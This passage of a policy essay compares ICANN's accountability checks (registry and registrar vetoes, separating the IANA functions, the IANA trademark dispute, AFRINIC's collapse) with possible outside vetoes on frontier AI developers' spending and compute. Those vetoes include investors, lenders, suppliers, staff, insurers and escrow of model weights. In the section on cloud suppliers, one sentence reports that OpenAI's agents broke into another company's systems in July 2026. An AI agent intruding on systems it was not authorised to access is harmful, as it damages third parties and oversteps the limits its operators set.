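The ASO's letter of December 2019, in which the registries told ICANN they were considering using their powers, is still the best evidence of a threat. The board refused to allow the .org sale four months later, but the letter does not show whether the registries' threat or the California attorney general's mattered more.

### Registrars and the fees they pay

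Registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, have a separate veto over the variable fees they pay ICANN. The bylaws let the board set ICANN's fees after public comment, but the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement, ICANN's standard contract with registrars, requires approval of the variable fees by registrars that together account for two-thirds of all registrar fees.

The registrars' veto is in some ways a stronger check than the Empowered Community's. Registrars paying just over a third of the fees can block a change by doing nothing, whereas a participant in the Empowered Community who stays silent helps the board. Votes are weighted by fees paid, so a few large companies such as GoDaddy could easily coordinate without having to persuade governments or user groups. They would also be withholding income, which ICANN would notice sooner than a petition.

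But if the registrars refuse, the standard registry contract lets ICANN collect the money from the registries instead. Registries without price caps, including those for .org and .info, could then pass the cost back to the registrars in their wholesale prices. A refusal would therefore leave ICANN's spending unchanged, whereas a community rejection would hold up the disputed spending until the board produced a budget that the community would accept.

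The registrars also have little reason to use their veto for anyone else's benefit. In July 2025 ICANN raised the fee they pay from 18 to 20 cents for each year of a registration, and most registrars can pass the extra two cents on to customers more easily than they can organise to reject the increase.

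## Who could veto an AI company's spending or computing power

ICANN's community can reject the organisation's budget, but no outside body votes on a frontier AI developer's. The developer's executives and directors decide how much to spend on chips, data centres and staff, and outsiders usually learn the totals later, if at all. Anthropic disclosed its commitments in October 2026, after it had signed the contracts, because American law requires a company to publish financial information before it sells shares to the public.

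The totals depend on what one counts. The Information estimated up to $517 billion for Anthropic. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) found between $542 billion and $567 billion in the company's first public filing. Anthropic amended the filing a week later, and the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion in *Anthropic, Amended*. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the pace of Anthropic's third quarter, which brought in just under $17 billion.

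### Promises the companies made to themselves

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People who knew the team's work told Fortune that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests and that its share had never come close to 20 percent. They also said nobody had settled how to calculate the figure.

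That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Altman soon wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the company. The new commitment was no longer tied to what OpenAI had owned or rented in 2023, but it let the company decide what counted as safety work. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it kept either commitment.

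The original wording would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20 percent of what it had at the start is less than 1 percent of its total three years later. The bigger problem was that only OpenAI's executives could allocate the chips. Team members who disagreed could complain or leave, and the team's leaders left.

In November 2026, Anthropic made a different kind of promise: it delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei presented the delay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. According to the passage reproduced on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*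 (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic did give something up, but the delay is not a check like the community's veto at ICANN. No outsider imposed it or could stop Anthropic from ending it early, although METR's embedded team could report that it had. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

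Forecasters also doubt that the delay will slow progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks more of another of Amodei's experiments, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research. It estimates that keeping to that wait throughout a period of rapid progress would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The pretraining delay may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic's main aim was to improve security and alignment, and its engineers get six more weeks for that.

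### What investors and lenders can block

Investors in private companies usually negotiate the right to veto certain decisions, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank above theirs, or borrowing more than an agreed amount. These rights protect the value of their stake and rarely limit how many chips the company can buy.

In January 2025, after demanding documents from the companies, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity through their investments, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

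Microsoft's rights over OpenAI came closest to a veto over an AI company's computing power. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then had the first chance to supply any new capacity, a right it gave up when OpenAI reorganised that October. In the same deal, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Microsoft used its power over where OpenAI got its computers to keep a customer, and it had no reason to want OpenAI to train less.

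SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, promised OpenAI $40 billion in March 2025, on the condition that it could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring two months before the deadline. OpenAI had already wanted to restructure, so the condition may have affected only the timing, but it pushed the company towards its investors' interests. No investor is publicly known to have used such a right to make a frontier developer slow down.

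Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that the largest pension funds and asset managers might veto an AI company's spending or computing power. These funds own shares in nearly every large company, including the banks and manufacturers that now rely on AI, so if a model failed badly they would lose money on both the AI company and its customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the funds to ask each laboratory who can stop it, publish which ones have answered, and vote their shares accordingly. Voting would achieve little at Anthropic, which planned to raise at least $56 billion by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' single share outvotes all the buyers of those shares combined, so a fund that thinks Anthropic is spending recklessly can only sell.

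Lenders have a more practical power to block Anthropic's computing capacity, because much of what it has ordered does not exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to find finance, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure a lease. Nearly all of this spending falls after September 2027. If banks and bond investors stopped lending to the companies that build data centres, Anthropic could lose that capacity whatever its directors wanted.

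Lenders care about repayment, and a borrower rejected by one lender can try another. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion data centre that Oracle was planning for OpenAI in Michigan. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen a different investor and that talks were on schedule.

The contracts would also make any veto awkward to use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers. Even under a freeze like ICANN's caretaker budget, Anthropic would still owe most of the coming year's bill, for computers it could not fully use. It told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

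### Suppliers that can cut off a customer

A compute provider can stop a developer's work faster than any investor can. In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre in Memphis with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, three months after Musk called Anthropic "evil". Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

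The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, and that Musk says SpaceX asked for the short term. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filings, the first notice could come in January 2027, and the two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX could therefore take away a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity without giving a reason or getting anyone else's support, which no participant in ICANN's community can do to ICANN.

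Musk would be a poor judge of when to use such a veto. SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, a rival model, so outsiders could not tell whether he was acting for safety or for market share. SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue, since one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026. Google has a similar problem. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40 percent of Google's outstanding cloud orders.

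Cloud companies have wide powers over ordinary customers. Amazon's published agreement lets it suspend an account whose use of its services poses a security risk to Amazon or to anyone else. Read literally, that would cover a developer whose agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But the largest customers negotiate their own contracts, whose terms are mostly secret. There is no public record of a supplier suspending OpenAI over that incident, or any frontier developer over safety.

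Suppliers have cut off services to other customers. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier and reported no evidence of harm. It now hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the claims, while some of its own employees protested. On 25 September Microsoft announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

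The review was external only in a limited sense, because Microsoft chose and paid the law firm, and the reviewers used Microsoft's business records without looking at the customer's data. Even so, outsiders supplied the facts that changed Microsoft's decision. It is less clear how the decision affected the surveillance, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

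Amazon had gone further in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks, then returned with another host. Both customers provided little of their supplier's income, and keeping them brought bad publicity. A frontier developer might also bring bad publicity, but it accounts for far more of its supplier's income.

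### Who can refuse the suppliers

AI developers have few suppliers to choose from. By most estimates in 2025, Nvidia sold more than four fifths of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, made about nine tenths of the most advanced chips of every kind, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print them. Synergy Research Group calculated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure that year.

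Anthropic's purchases are even more concentrated. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud spending in its filing, of which at least $389.9 billion, about 82 percent, goes to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three are also Anthropic's investors, competitors and customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders. They also profit when Anthropic's value rises. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock.

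The biggest customers have some bargaining power. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across four makers' chips, and it is leasing its own data centres for $125.2 billion over five years. These steps help the buyers with price and supply, but none of them has an obvious reason to ask Nvidia or Amazon to sell less to everyone else.

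Governments can block a supplier's sales outright. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government said it would grant the licences. The restriction worked while it lasted, but it did not apply to American buyers.

Town and county governments may have refused more computing power on behalf of a community than anyone else. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes growing local opposition to data centres and distinguishes capacity a company has contracted for from capacity that has power and permits. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre that public records had linked to Amazon. The next month Google withdrew a plan in Indianapolis shortly before the council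 was to vote, and in October Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin. These elected bodies are a real check from outside the companies, but their objections concern water, electricity and noise, and the companies usually look for another site. The Tucson developer redesigned its project to use less water and carried on outside the city's control.

### What a veto over one company would achieve

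A veto that covers a single laboratory does not limit its rivals. Suppose three laboratories each trained their last model with 100 units of computing power and each plans to use 300 this year. If an outside body vetoes one laboratory's plan and returns it to last year's 100, the other two can still use 300.

Training methods also improve, so each unit does more every year. In 2025 Ball estimated the gain at around 400 percent a year. The table uses a slightly more cautious figure, with each unit now doing the work of four of last year's. In the last column, the two rivals rent the 200 units that the vetoed laboratory can no longer use.

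| | No veto | Veto, spare capacity idle | Veto, rivals rent the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoed laboratory | 300 units | 100 units | 100 units |
| Each rival | 300 units | 300 units | 400 units |
| All three together | 900 units | 700 units | 900 units |
| Vetoed laboratory, in last year's units | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Each rival, in last year's units | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The veto stops the laboratory from training the model it planned, which prevents any accident that only a model of that size could cause. It also gives reviewers more time to study the previous model. The laboratory's abilities can still grow, because 100 units now do four times the work they did last year. If methods kept improving at that rate, the laboratory could train the equivalent of the planned model on 100 units about nine and a half months later.

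The last column is the most worrying. Under contracts like Anthropic's, a company has to pay for capacity even if it can't use it, so it would want to sublet that capacity, and its suppliers would have other buyers waiting. The three laboratories together would then use as much computing power as before, and the largest model in the world would be bigger than without the veto.

The value of the veto in the middle column depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from whichever laboratory has the strongest model, the veto achieves nothing, because two rivals would still build models that strong. If every large training run carries its own risk, stopping one helps a little. Suppose a laboratory using 300 units has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, and one held to 100 units has a 1 percent chance. Holding one of the three laboratories to 100 units would then cut the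 chance of at least one accident from 5.9 percent to 4.9 percent, and holding all three to 100 units would cut it to 3 percent.

A veto over the final training run would also not cover the experiments that lead up to it. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. Partly for this reason, Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Some bills in Congress would let the government do this.

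### Who would hold the veto

Nobody has drawn up a list of veto holders for AI comparable to ICANN's five participants. A good veto holder would be independent of the company, know enough to judge a training plan, and sometimes have a reason to refuse one.

Staff know the most and have changed decisions before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff also influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. But most staff at frontier developers own shares, and when OpenAI's employees acted together in 2023,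 it was to restore the chief executive. The most worried may resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

Customers have the most immediate power over revenue. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. By June the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than its sales in a single quarter. It is offering discounts to customers that accept fixed minimum payments over several years, which would weaken this check. Businesses know whether a model works for them but not what its training involved, and they generally want the better model that a veto would delay. Some customers also need oversight themselves, since Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent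 of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that had violated its usage policy.

Insurers look promising because they lose money when something goes wrong and don't need the developer to succeed. But they have little data for pricing a catastrophe. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from company policies. A refusal to insure stops a company only if it cannot operate without insurance. American law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but not frontier developers, which can set aside their own money instead.

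National governments could get the necessary knowledge, since developers already let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine some models. But governments are not fully independent of the industry. The US government, for example, buys AI services, wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and owns part of Intel. A national government has the strongest reasons to use a veto when a model threatens its own security, and weaker reasons when the danger is mostly to people abroad.

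Civil society groups would be the most willing to refuse. Many take no money from the companies and lose nothing if a model comes out late, which also means they may object too readily. There is no agreement on which groups would be members, and experience with privacy or labour rights doesn't qualify a group to judge whether 300 units is too many. ICANN's closest equivalent, its committee for individual users, has petitioned twice and found no partner either time.

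Microsoft's decision about the Israeli unit suggests a way to divide the work. Journalists found the facts, employees and the public applied pressure, and Microsoft, which held the contract, acted. Cloud providers could set the condition that Rosenbacke and colleagues want by adding a contract clause that withholds capacity for a new training run if a named evaluator reports that the developer blocked its access. The provider then wouldn't have to judge the model itself. A provider that adopted the clause alone would probably lose the customer to a competitor. If all the providers adopted it together, they might face an antitrust suit for agreeing to refuse business, unless a government had permitted it.

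## Moving the work to another operator

Until 2016, the US government could take the IANA functions away from ICANN and give them to another contractor. The handover that year passed this option to the people who use the functions. In theory, the threat of losing the work enforces the other checks on ICANN, because users whom it ignores could move the work elsewhere. No users have ever done so, and some would find it much harder than others.

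### Who can leave ICANN, and how

ICANN carries out the functions through Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a separate California nonprofit that it set up in 2016. PTI depends on ICANN, which is its only member, funds it and appoints three of its five directors. But PTI has its own budget, records and contract, so a successor could take over the work without first separating it from the rest of ICANN.

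The domain registries monitor PTI through a Customer Standing Committee, which checks PTI's work each month against agreed targets, such as how quickly it should process a change to the root zone. If PTI keeps missing them, the committee can complain to PTI's board and then to ICANN's, but it can't move the work to another operator on its own.

That takes a wider review, which ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* describes. A team asks whether PTI has kept to its contract and whether the contract still suits its customers. The bylaws called for such a review at least every five years, though the community agreed in July 2026 to lengthen the interval. ICANN convened the first one in September 2018. The second produced four recommendations, which ICANN's board approved in September 2025. Neither led to a separation, which would have needed several more steps:

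1. The review team recommends setting up a working group on separation.
2. The councils for generic names and for country codes each agree by a supermajority, and ICANN's board approves.
3. The working group proposes a change, such as putting the contract out to tender or making PTI independent, and the councils and the board vote again.
4. If the board refuses, the Empowered Community can make it look again.

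NTIA could replace ICANN without anyone's permission, but the domain registries can do so only if ICANN's own board votes for it. A new operator would also need Verisign, now ICANN's contractor, to publish its changes.

The protocol engineers and the address registries have simpler terms, because they have their own agreements with ICANN.

| | Domain names | IP addresses | Protocol numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
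| Agreement | ICANN's contract with PTI | ICANN's 2016 contract with the five regional registries | A memorandum of 2000 between ICANN and the IETF |
| Who checks the service | The customer committee, monthly | A committee from the five regions, yearly | The IETF |
| How users leave | The four steps above | Decline to renew, or end the contract over a serious breach | Six months' notice |
| Whether ICANN must agree | Yes, its board votes | No | No |

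These checks are routine. In March 2026, the address registries' committee was finishing its report on IANA's 2025 performance (NRO, *IANA RC Teleconference*, 2026). ICANN (2026) still cites the 2000 memorandum, along with a 2025 agreement, when describing its work with the IETF.

The users who could most easily leave ICANN are also the ones whose departure would cost it the least money. Its income comes almost entirely from fees on domain names, and it maintains the protocol registers for free. If the IETF left, ICANN would lose standing with the engineers who design the internet. That would matter to ICANN, but its budget would barely change.

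### Who owns the name IANA

A new operator would need the IANA name and website as well as the records. Software around the world fetches files from iana.org, including the public keys that computers use to check the root's digital signatures, and decades of technical documents refer readers there for protocol numbers. If the old operator lost the contract but kept the name and website, it would still look like IANA to almost everyone.

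ICANN used to own the IANA trademarks and the domain names iana.org, iana.com and iana.net. AFRINIC's *Agreements on IANA Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)* explains that the address registries proposed moving them. On 30 September 2016 ICANN gave them to the IETF Trust, which already held rights in the IETF's standards, and the trust licensed them back to ICANN.

A Community Coordination Group of nine people, three each for names, addresses and protocols, oversees the trust. *IANA Intellectual Property* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026) sets out the group's powers. The trust needs the group's written approval to license the name to a new operator. Each of the group's three co-chairs represents one function and can order the trust to end ICANN's licence for it. If the trust itself commits a serious breach, it has 60 days to fix it. If it doesn't, 90 days of talks and 90 days of mediation follow, and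 then the trust must hand the name to whomever the group chooses.

The arrangement is weak on the domain side. The names community is not a legal person, so ICANN signed on its behalf. As a result, ICANN both uses the name and represents some of the people who are supposed to control that use.

The protection appears to have failed its first serious test. A Delaware nonprofit, the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation, has been replacing the trust since December 2022. On 15 April 2026, Olivier Crépin-Leblond, a former chair of ICANN's committee for individual users, wrote to ICANN's board chair that the trust appeared to have transferred the IANA name to this corporation without the group's approval. The corporation then licensed the name back to the trust, and the same person apparently signed for both sides. Crépin-Leblond also wrote that in ten years the group had never held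 the first meeting at which it was supposed to adopt its rules. He urged ICANN to commission an independent investigation and not to sign five new agreements that would put the corporation in the trust's place. He presented these points as grounds for inquiry, not as legal findings.

In a letter that Housley (2025) circulated to the IETF in December 2025, *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws*, the users' committee called the failure to get approval "regrettable" but still supported the transfer. On the same mailing list, Jay Daley, the IETF's executive director, read the 2016 agreement as requiring approval, while another participant thought it required only consultation. Another contributor called the IANA holdings a "temporary favor" and a huge time sink, and said the trust should pass them to someone who wanted them.

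Crépin-Leblond's strongest claim is that nothing supports the new agreements' statement that the group consented. Emails forwarded by Christopher Wilkinson (2025) in *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect* weaken this claim. Russ Housley, one of the co-chairs, proposed a letter that would consent to the transfer, confirm the earlier agreements and record the group's displeasure. Several members replied that they had no objection. Wilkinson wanted more time and abstained (Shatan, 2025). But the group should have authorised the transfer beforehand, and was instead approving it by email, over Christmas and without written rules. Greg Shatan, another co-chair, urged the group to start meeting regularly and attend to its procedures, calling it "a necessary cog" in ICANN's accountability (Shatan, 2025).

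He also objects that a corporation can merge or dissolve in ways a trust cannot, and that nobody assessed whether this one was suitable. Deen (2026) partly answers this in *Update to Recognize the IETF IPMC as the IETF Trust Successor*. The bodies that choose the corporation's directors can't lose that right unless their own director agrees, which is stricter than the trust's rule. But those bodies all belong to the IETF or the Internet Society, so the rule doesn't protect the domain and address registries.

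In July 2026 the IETF reported that the IANA name would move only once every party had signed. All five address registries and the IETF's administrative company had signed, and the IETF did not mention ICANN. ICANN's log of letters listed no reply to Crépin-Leblond by 15 July. Deen's draft, dated 30 November, treats the trust's property as already transferred but doesn't mention the IANA name specifically.

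No user of the root noticed any of this. The group's complaints helped persuade the corporation to amend its bylaws in December 2025 to recognise the 2016 agreement, and the transfer now depends on signatures. Still, the owner gave the name away without asking the people it was holding it for, and those people spent about two years repairing the damage.

### The African registry

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), based in Mauritius, is one of the five regional address registries. It shows what happens when an organisation close to the root fails.

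In 2021 AFRINIC tried to expel Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles that held about six million of its addresses and leased many of them outside Africa. Cloud Innovation sued, and a court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for a time. By the end of 2022 AFRINIC had no chief executive and too few directors to make decisions. The Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver in September 2023. The receiver annulled a board election in June 2025 after allegations about proxy votes, and members elected a new board that September.

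AFRINIC's receiver is still in place. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reports that the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint Mike Silber, a former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027. The receiver had asked the court for release, but Cloud Innovation opposed the request. AFRINIC held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026 (AFRINIC, 2026). However, CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reports that Cloud Innovation's petition to dissolve AFRINIC returns to court in 2027. The membership list is also in dispute. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company cites an official extract from October and a court order of June 2025, and is contesting a legal notice from the receiver.

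Nobody moved AFRINIC's work elsewhere during these five years. ICANN's 2001 rules on regional registries cover how to recognise a new registry but not how to withdraw recognition. The registries have been drafting replacement rules that would let ICANN withdraw recognition and would oblige a failed registry to cooperate in a handover. The second draft was out for comment in September 2025, according to ICANN's *2025-09-10 At-Large Consolidated Policy Working Group (CPWG)* (2025).

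African networks stayed online throughout because AFRINIC's staff kept the register running. This was lucky, but it removed much of the urgency. The internet's own institutions had no backstop, so a court in Mauritius provided one, although litigation in the same courts had helped to paralyse AFRINIC. AFRINIC is also a party to the contract that lets the address registries leave ICANN, but for about three years it had no working board to decide whether to use that right.

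### What it costs to change AI supplier

An AI company's customers can leave without anyone's consent, and a programmer may need only an afternoon to move a request from one model to another. The harder work comes afterwards, because a business has usually adjusted its instructions to the quirks of one model and checked that the answers are good enough, and it may have to do both again. If the model runs as an agent, taking dozens of steps with the business's tools, a small difference in behaviour at one step can spoil all the later ones.

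Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a month on one model and a rival's model costs 20 percent less. Switching would save $10,000 a month, so if adapting and retesting the firm's systems costs $150,000, the firm would need 15 months to break even. Both suppliers will probably have replaced their models by then. A modest difference in price or conduct is therefore rarely worth switching for, though a large gap in quality can be.

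Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that only 11 percent of the business teams surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Those that changed supplier did so mainly for better performance. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which did well in the survey. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50 to 25 percent in two years. Few teams could be changing supplier while OpenAI's share falls if firms add suppliers and give them new work instead of moving old work. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 percent of large companies were using five or more models.

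Shared standards make moving easier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI agents a common format for using outside tools, so a firm that uses it to connect its database to one model doesn't have to rebuild the connection for another. Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation in December 2025, much as ICANN gave up the IANA name. But Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, found that a few people and companies still make the decisions about such protocols, without the formal accountability of the IETF.

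Changing cloud provider is harder than changing model. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched in a year, partly because of fees for moving data out and differences between the providers' systems. Many companies hold accounts with several clouds, but they often put different work on each, so one can't take over if another fails. When Amazon's data centres in Virginia failed for much of a day in October 2025, services around the world went down. The leading developers sell their models through more than one cloud, which helps a customer in a dispute with its cloud provider but not with the developer.

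Open-weight models are the only fallback that no supplier can withdraw. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Large ones are still hard to run. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with about eight of the best chips available at the time. Menlo found that open models handled only 13 percent of business work, down from 19 percent six months earlier. They are a good fallback for a hospital or bank that has tested one in advance, but much less useful to a firm that starts looking on the day its supplier fails.

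### Why a model can't be reassigned like a register

A successor to PTI would take over a set of public records that nobody owns. The data are small, and the rules for changing them are published. Once Verisign and the other users accepted the new operator, the old operator's copy would no longer matter.

A model's weights are a company's most valuable secret. Moving them to a second operator means copying them, and the first operator may still have them unless someone can prove it deleted every copy. The new operator also needs thousands of chips to serve many customers, the software that runs the model, the filters and monitoring that catch misuse, and people who know how the model goes wrong. No community has a contract that entitles it to ask for any of this.

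In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many people protested that the company brought GPT-4o back within days, at first for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Users who relied on GPT-4o could complain or cancel, but they couldn't take it to another company.

If ICANN ran the root badly, moving the work to a better operator would solve the problem, because the root zone is harmless in itself. With AI, if the danger lies in the model, moving it to a new operator would not remove the danger.

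### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service that let people talk to invented characters, passed to a new operator under a court's supervision. Families had sued it over the deaths of underage users. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

American bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets with a judge's approval. If the company's privacy policy rules out passing on personal data, the judge can allow the transfer only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to review it. Character.AI's records were unusually sensitive because people had confided in the characters for years. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

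In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and the sale still needed the court's approval. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promised that the service would keep running and that adults' data would transfer with it, while the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. The attorneys general may have won that exception, but Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025, so it may have had little to concede. The attorneys general had not succeeded by then on the main point, the sale of adults' chats.

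The sale of 23andMe is a close precedent. After the genetic testing company went bankrupt in March 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling customers' data without their consent. A judge still approved the sale, for $305 million, to a nonprofit led by the company's founder. Meanwhile, about 1.9 million of the company's roughly 15 million customers had asked it to delete their data. Individuals can still keep their data out of a sale this way, but most don't.

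The most valuable part of Character.AI had moved two years earlier. In August 2024 Google hired the company's founders and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, for a reported $2.7 billion, more than 80 times the winning bid. No court had to approve the deal, and users had no say in it. By 2025 the company was building mainly on other firms' open models, so the buyer got an app, its characters, its users and their conversations. The bankruptcy is weak evidence of what a court would do with the weights of a frontier model, which rivals and foreign governments would badly want.

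### Escrow and step-in rights

In business software, the standard protection against a supplier's collapse is escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. ICANN uses a fuller version for generic domains. A registry must regularly deposit a copy of its records with an escrow agent and set aside money for emergencies, and ICANN keeps emergency operators on standby with the right to step in. ICANN first used them in December 2017, when the company behind .wed failed. Nominet, which runs Britain's .uk, took over, and holders of .wed names kept them.

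Escrow firms now offer to hold AI models too, but no published proposal appears to have worked out such a scheme for frontier weights. A scheme would have to settle what triggers a release, who may receive the model, and who pays for the chips to run it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't cover the company's closure, which is the case escrow is meant for.

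The usual objection is that each extra copy of a model gives thieves another target, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal one. ICANN's handling of the root's master key suggests a partial answer. Seven volunteers from different countries each hold part of what is needed to rebuild the key from its backup, and any five of them are enough. An agent could likewise store encrypted weights and divide the key among several trustees. That would protect a model in storage, but a successor running it would need the same defences as the original developer.

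Finding a successor is the harder problem. Nominet already knew how to run a registry when it took over .wed, which was tiny. The organisations that could run a frontier model for millions of customers are mostly the developer's rivals and the cloud companies, and there are few of either. Microsoft comes closest to having a step-in right today, through its licence to OpenAI's technology. It got that licence as an investor and has no duty to the public when it uses it.

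Escrow therefore makes more sense for keeping a model running than for disciplining its developer. A hospital network that depends on a model could reasonably ask for a guarantee that someone will run it for six months after the developer fails, while the hospitals test a replacement. Banks in the European Union must already have exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Releasing a model from escrow to punish unsafe conduct would be perverse, since it would give more people access to a model that its own maker had handled badly. To restrain the developer, a trustee would need the power to make it stop running the model, which escrow agents don't have.

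## Courts, attorneys general and AI laws as the remaining backstop

A court can order a developer to stop running a model, which an escrow agent can't do. In 2020 California's attorney general told ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry, and ICANN blocked it. State attorneys general have since negotiated with OpenAI over its corporate structure, and California's attorney general has sued the company over safety. Three states have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers.

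### The sale of .org

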